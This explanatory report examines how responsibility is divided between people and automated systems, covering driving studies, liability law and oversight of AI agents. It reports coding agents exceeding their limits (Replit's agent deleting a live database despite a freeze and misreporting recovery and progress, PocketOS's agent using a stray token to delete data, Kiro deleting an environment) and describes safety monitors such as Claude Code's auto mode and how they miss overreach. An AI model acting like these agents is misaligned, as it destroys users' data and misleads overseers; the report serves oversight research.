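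A more direct test used pairs of commutes that were identical except for a traffic jam on the route not taken. Participants held the commuter 6.5 points more responsible when the other route would have succeeded, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.8, so the effect may be zero.

The averages also hide large differences between participants. Of the six models compared, the one based on time at the wheel best predicted the ratings of 21 of the 50 people, and the full model best predicted the ratings of only three. Many people therefore seem to judge responsibility roughly by time in control, the measure that failed in the Assistron study, where a few seconds of human control saved the task. The experiment covered only failures, so it doesn't show how people divide credit for a success.

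### How responsible the person at the controls feels

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the 2026 Delft study cited earlier on steering conflict, put 24 drivers in a simulator where only they could prevent a crash. The driver and the automation both steered as the car overtook slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h. Once in every automated drive, the automation steered into a motorcyclist's path without warning.

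Each person drove four times with force feedback on the steering wheel and four times with traded control. In the traded mode, the automation released control when the driver applied more than a small force, and began to take over again about a second after the driver stopped applying force.

With force feedback, drivers reacted sooner, kept a safer time gap from the motorcyclist and used less force. They also tended to feel more in control. But they felt about equally responsible in both modes, and their ratings were not detectably related to how often they took over or how far they departed from the automation's path.

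Drivers felt more in control when they reacted later. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. If so, a driver's sense of control is poor evidence of how well they controlled the car.

The researchers had told participants that the automation might cause collisions and that drivers needed to step in when it behaved unsafely. The researchers suggest that this instruction was enough for drivers to accept responsibility, even where the system made it hard to fulfil. One participant reported feeling less responsible when the wheel forced a move, and another when they had disengaged from steering. All 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the university community, and the automation failed in every automated drive, so they were probably more alert than ordinary motorists.

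To say whether people feel *too* responsible, we need something to compare their feelings with. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a measure in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation* (2020). It is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know what the automation did:

$$\text{human share} = \frac{H(Z \mid \text{automation})}{H(Z)}$$

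$Z$ is the outcome and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. Suppose a scanner flags half of all parcels and a worker decides which ones to open. If the worker always follows the scanner, its signal fully predicts the outcome and the worker's share is 0. If the worker decides by coin toss, the share is 1. If the worker goes against the scanner at random one time in ten, the share is 0.47.

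The last figure may seem high, but it would be the same whether the worker was correcting the scanner's errors or making new ones. It measures how much the outcome depends on the person, not whether the person helped. It is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular loss.

In *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), Douer and Meyer compared this measure with people's behaviour and feelings of responsibility in a classification task. All three were strongly related, except when people were bad at the task and had a much better system to help them. These people relied on the system less than they should have and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

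### Correcting the wrong decision

People who accept responsibility for a failure may still misjudge which of their decisions caused it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers. Every minute, one adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The player made the final decision. A game lasted up to seven minutes, and the final score didn't show which decisions had mattered.

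Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence and much less on the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together.

After a bad game, many players kept the same defence and delayed their attack. They thus departed from the attack adviser's advice, although the defence adviser's advice had done more harm. This is the credit assignment problem again, with a person as the learner. A company that retrained its advisers on such corrections might change the wrong one.

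Parakh and Feigh relied mainly on how people played to infer whom they blamed. But a player who delays the attack after a heavy loss may only be keeping aircraft in reserve, not blaming the attack adviser. The study still shows that what a person corrects after a failure is weak evidence of what caused it.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Sometimes it seems unfair to hold anyone responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He was concerned with machines that learn after they leave the factory, whose behaviour neither the maker nor the operator can predict or fully control. For example, an AI support agent might develop a habit of telling customers to erase their phones. A customer who follows this advice trusted the agent in good faith, the operator never saw the message, and the developer may never have seen the habit in testing.

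In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person who had little control over a system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is usually whoever was closest to the failure, such as a pilot who regains control of a malfunctioning aircraft with seconds to react.

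The same failure can produce both. If nobody at the phone company accepts responsibility for the agent's habit, the easiest person to blame is the customer who pressed "erase".

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard to prevent this in 2018, called meaningful human control. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant people's reasons. An agent that knows a customer wants to keep their photos doesn't suggest erasing the phone.
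- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace responsibility for what the system does to at least one person. In later versions, that person must also be aware of the responsibility.

The standard doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a well-designed system could meet it while running on its own. A system could fail it even with a person at the controls if that person can't understand or stop what is happening.

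One objection is that the standard doesn't specify whose reasons count. A driver may want to speed while the manufacturer and the regulator want the car to refuse, so the car can track one party's reasons only by ignoring another's. Tracing can also *create* a crumple zone. A company could appoint one supervisor for a thousand simultaneous calls, have that supervisor sign a form accepting responsibility, and claim that every action traces to a person. Later versions of the standard rule this out in principle by requiring that people have enough ability and authority to control the outcome, but someone still has to decide how much is enough.

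The standard is also hard to measure. The Delft researchers tested 15 predicted links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings of control, understanding, cooperation and responsibility. They confirmed one, and another was significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction. With 24 drivers, the study could easily have missed real links. The researchers also acknowledge that feeling in control doesn't prove that the conditions are met. Making drivers step in more often might keep them feeling responsible, but it could also make the car less safe.

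### How a jury divided a crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Reuters (2025), the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims, so the verdict didn't require him to pay the other $86.4 million.

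Tesla's central argument was that McGee was the sole cause. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car in the world would have stopped when its driver was telling it to go. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane.

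The accelerator argument is strongest against the demand for better braking. It is less convincing against the other two demands, which concern the car's effect on the driver. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee might have kept watching it. Tesla concedes in its motion that safety features "may embolden a few reckless drivers", though it says they protect countless others. As in the sepsis example, the machine may have affected the outcome partly by changing what the person did, and nobody can rerun McGee's drive to find out how much.

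Unlike the formal degrees of responsibility discussed earlier, the shares of fault a jury assigns have to add up to 100%, because they are used to divide the damages. They also reflect how badly each party behaved, which a purely causal measure leaves out.

How much a defendant owes for its share of fault depends heavily on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing, so with the same split of fault, Tesla could have owed $42.6 million in compensation if someone else was hurt, or none if the driver was. The school's earlier article, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, says that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

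The 67% doesn't clearly confirm what Awad and colleagues found, because the human and machine drivers in their study made matching mistakes, while the mistakes here were very different. The jury may simply have thought that McGee behaved worse. The punitive award of 200 million dollars is also hard to reconcile with the prediction that juries will be too lenient on manufacturers.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

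The Chamber, a business federation, supports Tesla in its *Amicus Brief* in Benavides v. Tesla (2026). It argues that the three missing features weren't standard in 2019 and that some would have made driving less safe. For example, a car that brakes for obstacles outside its lane may also brake for ones that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it. The Chamber also warns that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if adding one creates a duty to add more.

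Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment. Failing that, they ask it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla says the limit should be based on its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The 33% of responsibility that the jury assigned to Tesla would then determine the punitive damages as well as the compensation it owes.

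### Which rules fit an AI agent?

Unlike a driver-assistance system, which does roughly the same thing on every road, an agent that plans its own steps may do something neither its user nor its developer had in mind. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that American courts can handle such cases with rules they already apply to people who work together, choosing the rule based on who was planning what at the time of the harm.

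| Who was planning | Example | Closest existing rule | Who would usually be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | an agent asked to arrange meetings agrees to pay for a sponsorship | independent contractors | developer or deployer, unless the user approved the means |
| The agent advises and the person acts | lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | professional reliance on advice | the professional if the system gave proper warnings, otherwise the developer |
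| The agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm | an employee who abandons the job | developer |
| The person controls every step | a text editor | ordinary product liability | the maker, if the product was defective |

The sponsorship example comes from a reported incident in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars. He couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

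Under Yao's framework, a court would look for a logged chain of steps from the user's goal to the harmful act. That chain exists here because the sponsorship was a way of getting into Davos, so the agent hadn't abandoned its task. The court would then ask whether the user approved the means. A general request for meetings shouldn't authorise a payment this large, so the developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could commit money without asking. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

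Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. An agent should get confirmation before risky acts, show how uncertain its advice is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can alter. If the records are missing, a court could hold that against the company.

The comparison with human workers is weak in one respect, since a contractor or employee who abandons the job can be sued but an AI agent can't. When the old rule releases the employer, Yao's version moves the liability to the developer. That may be good policy, but it needs a separate justification, which Yao finds mainly in product liability law.

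The categories can also be hard to apply when a person and an agent influence each other. A companion chatbot might drift because of what the user writes, and the log would show the order of their messages but not which of them caused the drift. The second category works best for professionals, who have a duty to check advice. A customer who erases a phone on a support agent's instructions has no such duty, and would have a stronger case against the company than the lawyers would.

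### Autonomy as a defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, limits how defendants can exploit the responsibility gap. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defences, such as arguing that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. The phone company couldn't escape liability for a wiped phone by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that the customer had ignored a warning.

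The law applies to both the user and the developer but, as Yao notes, doesn't determine how to divide responsibility between them. "The agent did it by itself" is no longer a defence, so a user whose agent has drifted would have to argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the developer was at fault.

The European Union has gone further in protecting victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A victim still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can presume either one in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

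The directive also treats a second wrongdoer differently than the Florida verdict did. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced; only the victim's own fault can reduce it. A bystander in Angulo's position could claim full compensation from the carmaker, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The victim wouldn't have to wait for anyone to work out the driver's percentage, or bear the loss if the driver couldn't pay.

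## What do overseers of deployed agents need in order to attribute outcomes?

In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live database while under instructions from its user to make no changes. The user, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from descriptions in ordinary language.

According to SaaStr, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent had a file of standing instructions not to make changes without explicit permission, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. It nevertheless ran "npm run db:push", a command developers normally use to update a database's structure. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that LatestLY's *Replit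 AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces, and said it should never have been possible.

Several earlier decisions made the deletion possible.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Build an app around a database of executives and companies | Lemkin |
| Forbid further changes | Lemkin |
| Use the same database for development and for the live app | Replit |
| Let the agent change that database during development | Replit |
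| Run the command | the agent |

The data would have survived if the agent hadn't run the command, or if Replit had kept a separate database for development. It would also have survived if Lemkin had stopped using an agent that, in his words, was "constantly ignoring code freezes". All three choices pass the but-for test, so it doesn't settle who should answer for the loss.

### Permission for a step and permission for the result

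Lemkin's ban was only a written instruction to the agent. Replit's software did not block the command, and Lemkin complained in posts quoted by the AI Incident Database that there was no way to enforce a freeze. The agent therefore had technical permission to change the database even though its user had forbidden it.

In other cases, a user permits every step but not their combined result. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a hypothetical record that contains 47 approvals but doesn't show where the approved steps lead. Suppose the phone company lets its support agent refund up to $50 without asking. If the agent gives one customer 40 refunds of $50, each refund is within the rules, but nobody has agreed to pay out $2,000.

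Huang counts the Replit deletion as an example of this gap. It seems a poor fit, since Lemkin had forbidden the decisive step itself, but the general point is sound. A limit on total refunds would solve the phone company's problem. Limits are harder to write for results that can't be added up, such as a series of small edits that together break a billing system.

Huang describes a proposal from Google DeepMind that would assign an agent a task only if software can verify the outcome. Each part of the agent's plan would carry a "delegation capability token", which specifies what the agent may do in that part. "Build me an app" would be too vague to delegate under this standard. The main objection is that people often use agents when they can't specify the result in advance.

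### What each safeguard can establish

An overseer can put five measures in place, and each helps with a different question.

| Measure | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A log of each change and who made it | What happened, and in what order? | whether a different act would have changed the outcome |
| Separate identities and permissions | Did a person or an agent act, and who allowed it? | why they acted |
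| Snapshots of the whole system | What would the agent have done in a slightly different situation? | how a person would have reacted |
| Confirmation before irreversible steps | Who could have stopped it? | whether that person understood the request |
| Comparison with cases handled without the agent | Does the agent make this outcome more common? | what caused one particular case |

### What a log adds to a score

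Many companies choose agents by their scores on benchmarks, which usually record only whether each task succeeded. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators also need to examine how the agent reached each outcome. They tested 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, had language models read the logs, and checked the results by hand.

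Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When Kirgis and colleagues removed these tasks, the models' average chance of passing a task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a rate of 1.6% on the flawed tasks. Some increase was almost inevitable, because the search for flaws began with tasks that nearly every agent failed. However, the hand check found specific errors in each task removed. A company that relied on the original scores would have blamed the agents for failures caused by errors in the benchmark.

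The logs also showed how agents responded when the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the policy, as happened in 13 of the sound tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. This comparison helps an overseer distinguish an agent that misreads the policy from one that customers can talk out of following it.

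Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent reaches a result matters as well as the result itself, because a test is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and reaching the right answer by luck or by dangerous steps is a bad sign. They concede that language models make mistakes when they read logs, but they consider reading logs easier than doing the original task.

A useful log must include the agent's instructions as well as its actions. A list of commands from the Replit session would show a routine database update, but not that Lemkin had banned it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding the purpose of the analysis first, which also helps an overseer decide what to record. Even with a complete log, an overseer may not be able to find the cause, as the low accuracy of automatic failure attribution showed.

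### Who used the key?

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the hosting company, Railway, gave every such token authority over the whole account. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored on the same volume.

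Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the company's system treated the request like any other authenticated command. The token showed which customer's account the request came from, but not whether a person or an agent had sent it. If the agent had used its own token, limited to the test environment, the request would have failed and the log would have recorded the agent as the sender.

Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested directly by software, including by an agent, took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to these requests.

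An agent identifier would extend separate identities to dealings between companies by labelling each request with the agent that sent it and the party it was acting for. According to a figure Huang cites, only 28% of organisations deploying autonomous AI can reliably connect an agent's actions to a responsible person. An identifier is still only as reliable as the credentials behind it. The PocketOS agent found a key that nobody had meant it to use, and it could have used another agent's identity in the same way.

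Permissions can also be too broad when the identity is clear. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let its Kiro coding agent make changes to a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the disruption affected one service in one region. It also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", as quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. These accounts are compatible because the broad permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out.

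### A backup is not always a replay

Snapshots let a company undo damage, but replaying an agent's decision requires much more than a backup. Lemkin's agent said it acted because the database appeared empty, so a rerun with a full database would not test the same decision.

According to Replit's documentation, rolling back a project leaves the database unchanged by default. Users can include the development database, but they have to restore the live one separately. An investigator who combined yesterday's code with today's data would be testing a situation that never occurred, so a snapshot should include both the code and the database. It should also include the conversation, the agent's permissions and the model version, since providers eventually retire old models.

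With a full snapshot, Replit could run the agent a hundred times in an isolated copy and count the deletions. It could then repeat the test with the ban at the top of the prompt, or give the agent access to the data recovery manual. Comparing the counts would show which change made the agent safer.

### Does an approval identify a decision-maker?

After an incident, a company may point out that a person approved the command. Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can help overseers judge how much weight such approvals deserve. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

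Most requests are harmless, so people could read carefully and still approve most of them. To check whether people were reading carefully, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model decides whether each action may proceed.

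| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was studying its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so developers working on real projects may be more careful. Still, the decline within a session suggests that people stop reading the requests.

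An approval reveals little about whether a command is dangerous. If one request in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 86.4% of the dangerous requests and 97% of the others, then about 0.9% of approved requests are dangerous, compared with 1% of all requests. The approval is a but-for cause of whatever follows, so it identifies someone who could have stopped the command, but that person may never have considered doing so.

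Approvals of whole plans are probably more informative than approvals of single requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of single requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the difference suggests people give them more thought. An overseer could ask for approval of the plan and of each irreversible step, and let routine commands run without approval. The log should record what the person saw and how many requests they had already answered, so an investigator can judge how much the approval means.

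Many users stop approving actions. Blockchain News, summarising an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let all actions run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and in more than 40% by the time they have used the tool 750 times. Over the same period, the share of turns they interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. If they don't step in, overseers can't tell from the log whether they agreed with an action or weren't watching.

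Auto mode became the default for most individual and team accounts in August 2026, so software now makes many of these decisions. It can also be wrong about what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test in which an earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting a project's shared history.

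### Would it have happened anyway?

Amazon defended Kiro by saying that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error but didn't. Both points are true, but neither shows how much the agent contributed. To show that, Amazon would need to know how often engineers with the same permissions delete a live environment by hand, and its statement doesn't include that rate.

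The phone company could run a proper comparison by sending a random sample of calls to human staff. Suppose two in every 1,000 customers helped by the agent lose their data, compared with one in every 1,000 helped by staff. Then at least half of the losses in the agent's calls would not have happened if staff had taken those calls, though the company couldn't tell which ones.

Comparisons without random assignment provide much weaker evidence. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the results with paid testers, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

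### When a whole team assumes that someone else will check

All of these measures work best when there is an act to record, but many team failures consist of something that nobody did. According to *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), such omissions explain much of why teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent running the same model.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445.

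The experiment compared a single agent doing the whole job with a team in which a manager divided the job among eight coders who couldn't message each other. Teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An overseer therefore can't use tests of a team's members, or one test of the team, to predict how safe the team will be.

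To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every agent's transcript and record whether anyone had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. The model also recorded whether agents passed the problem to someone else or explained it away. Teams running Mythos Preview tested less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they noticed. Each coder had finished its own part, but no one was responsible for the safety of the whole program, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

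The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. The table shows how much each one improved on the ordinary team, in percentage points averaged across five models, and how much of the sepsis improvement was associated with more testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
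| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file. This role made the team more likely to test and fix the program. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, barely affected testing. It seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Using both was the most reliable, although on the news task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

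Group chat helped some models much more than others. In the sepsis task, it improved the results of Mythos Preview teams by 54 points but made those of Opus 4.6 teams slightly worse. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Nor did telling *every* coder that it was personally responsible, since each of eight agents can easily leave a shared duty to the other seven.

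The 84% figure should be treated with some caution. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, but not the testing and fixing, so something else may have influenced both these behaviours and the results. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that wasn't statistically significant. All the agents were versions of Claude.

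Naming a lead also makes omissions easier to attribute. If nobody in a team of nine tests the program, the log has no entry for the missing test, and any of the nine could have run it. If one agent had been responsible for testing, the overseer would know whose omission to examine. The lead needs the authority to change files, because a lead who could only sign off on the result would be another moral crumple zone.

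### Privacy and records that agents write themselves

Better records of an agent's actions usually also capture what its user did. To find out whether a customer switched airplane mode back on, the phone company would have to monitor the customer's phone. It could ask to read a few relevant settings during the call and delete that data once the period for complaints has passed, but some disputes would then remain unresolved. Employees might also reasonably fear that their employer will use a log of their approvals to judge their work.

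Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing personal details from logs and giving only independent evaluators access to them. Companies can also study their users in aggregate, as Anthropic did with about 400,000 coding sessions. Aggregate figures are enough to estimate how often people step in, but not to determine who caused a particular deletion.

An agent's own account of an incident is a poor substitute for a log. Lemkin's agent said it had "panicked", and Crane published what he called a written confession from the agent that deleted his data. Both agents gave their explanations afterward, when a user asked. The explanations may be accurate, but a model can produce a plausible explanation even when it doesn't match what led to the action. Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether he could recover his data, which is much easier to check than why it acted. He also says it had earlier produced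 false reports about how well the app was working.

The system that carries out an agent's commands should write the log, and the agent should be unable to edit it. Auto mode follows a similar principle. The model that checks each action sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the checker became worse at catching actions that went too far.
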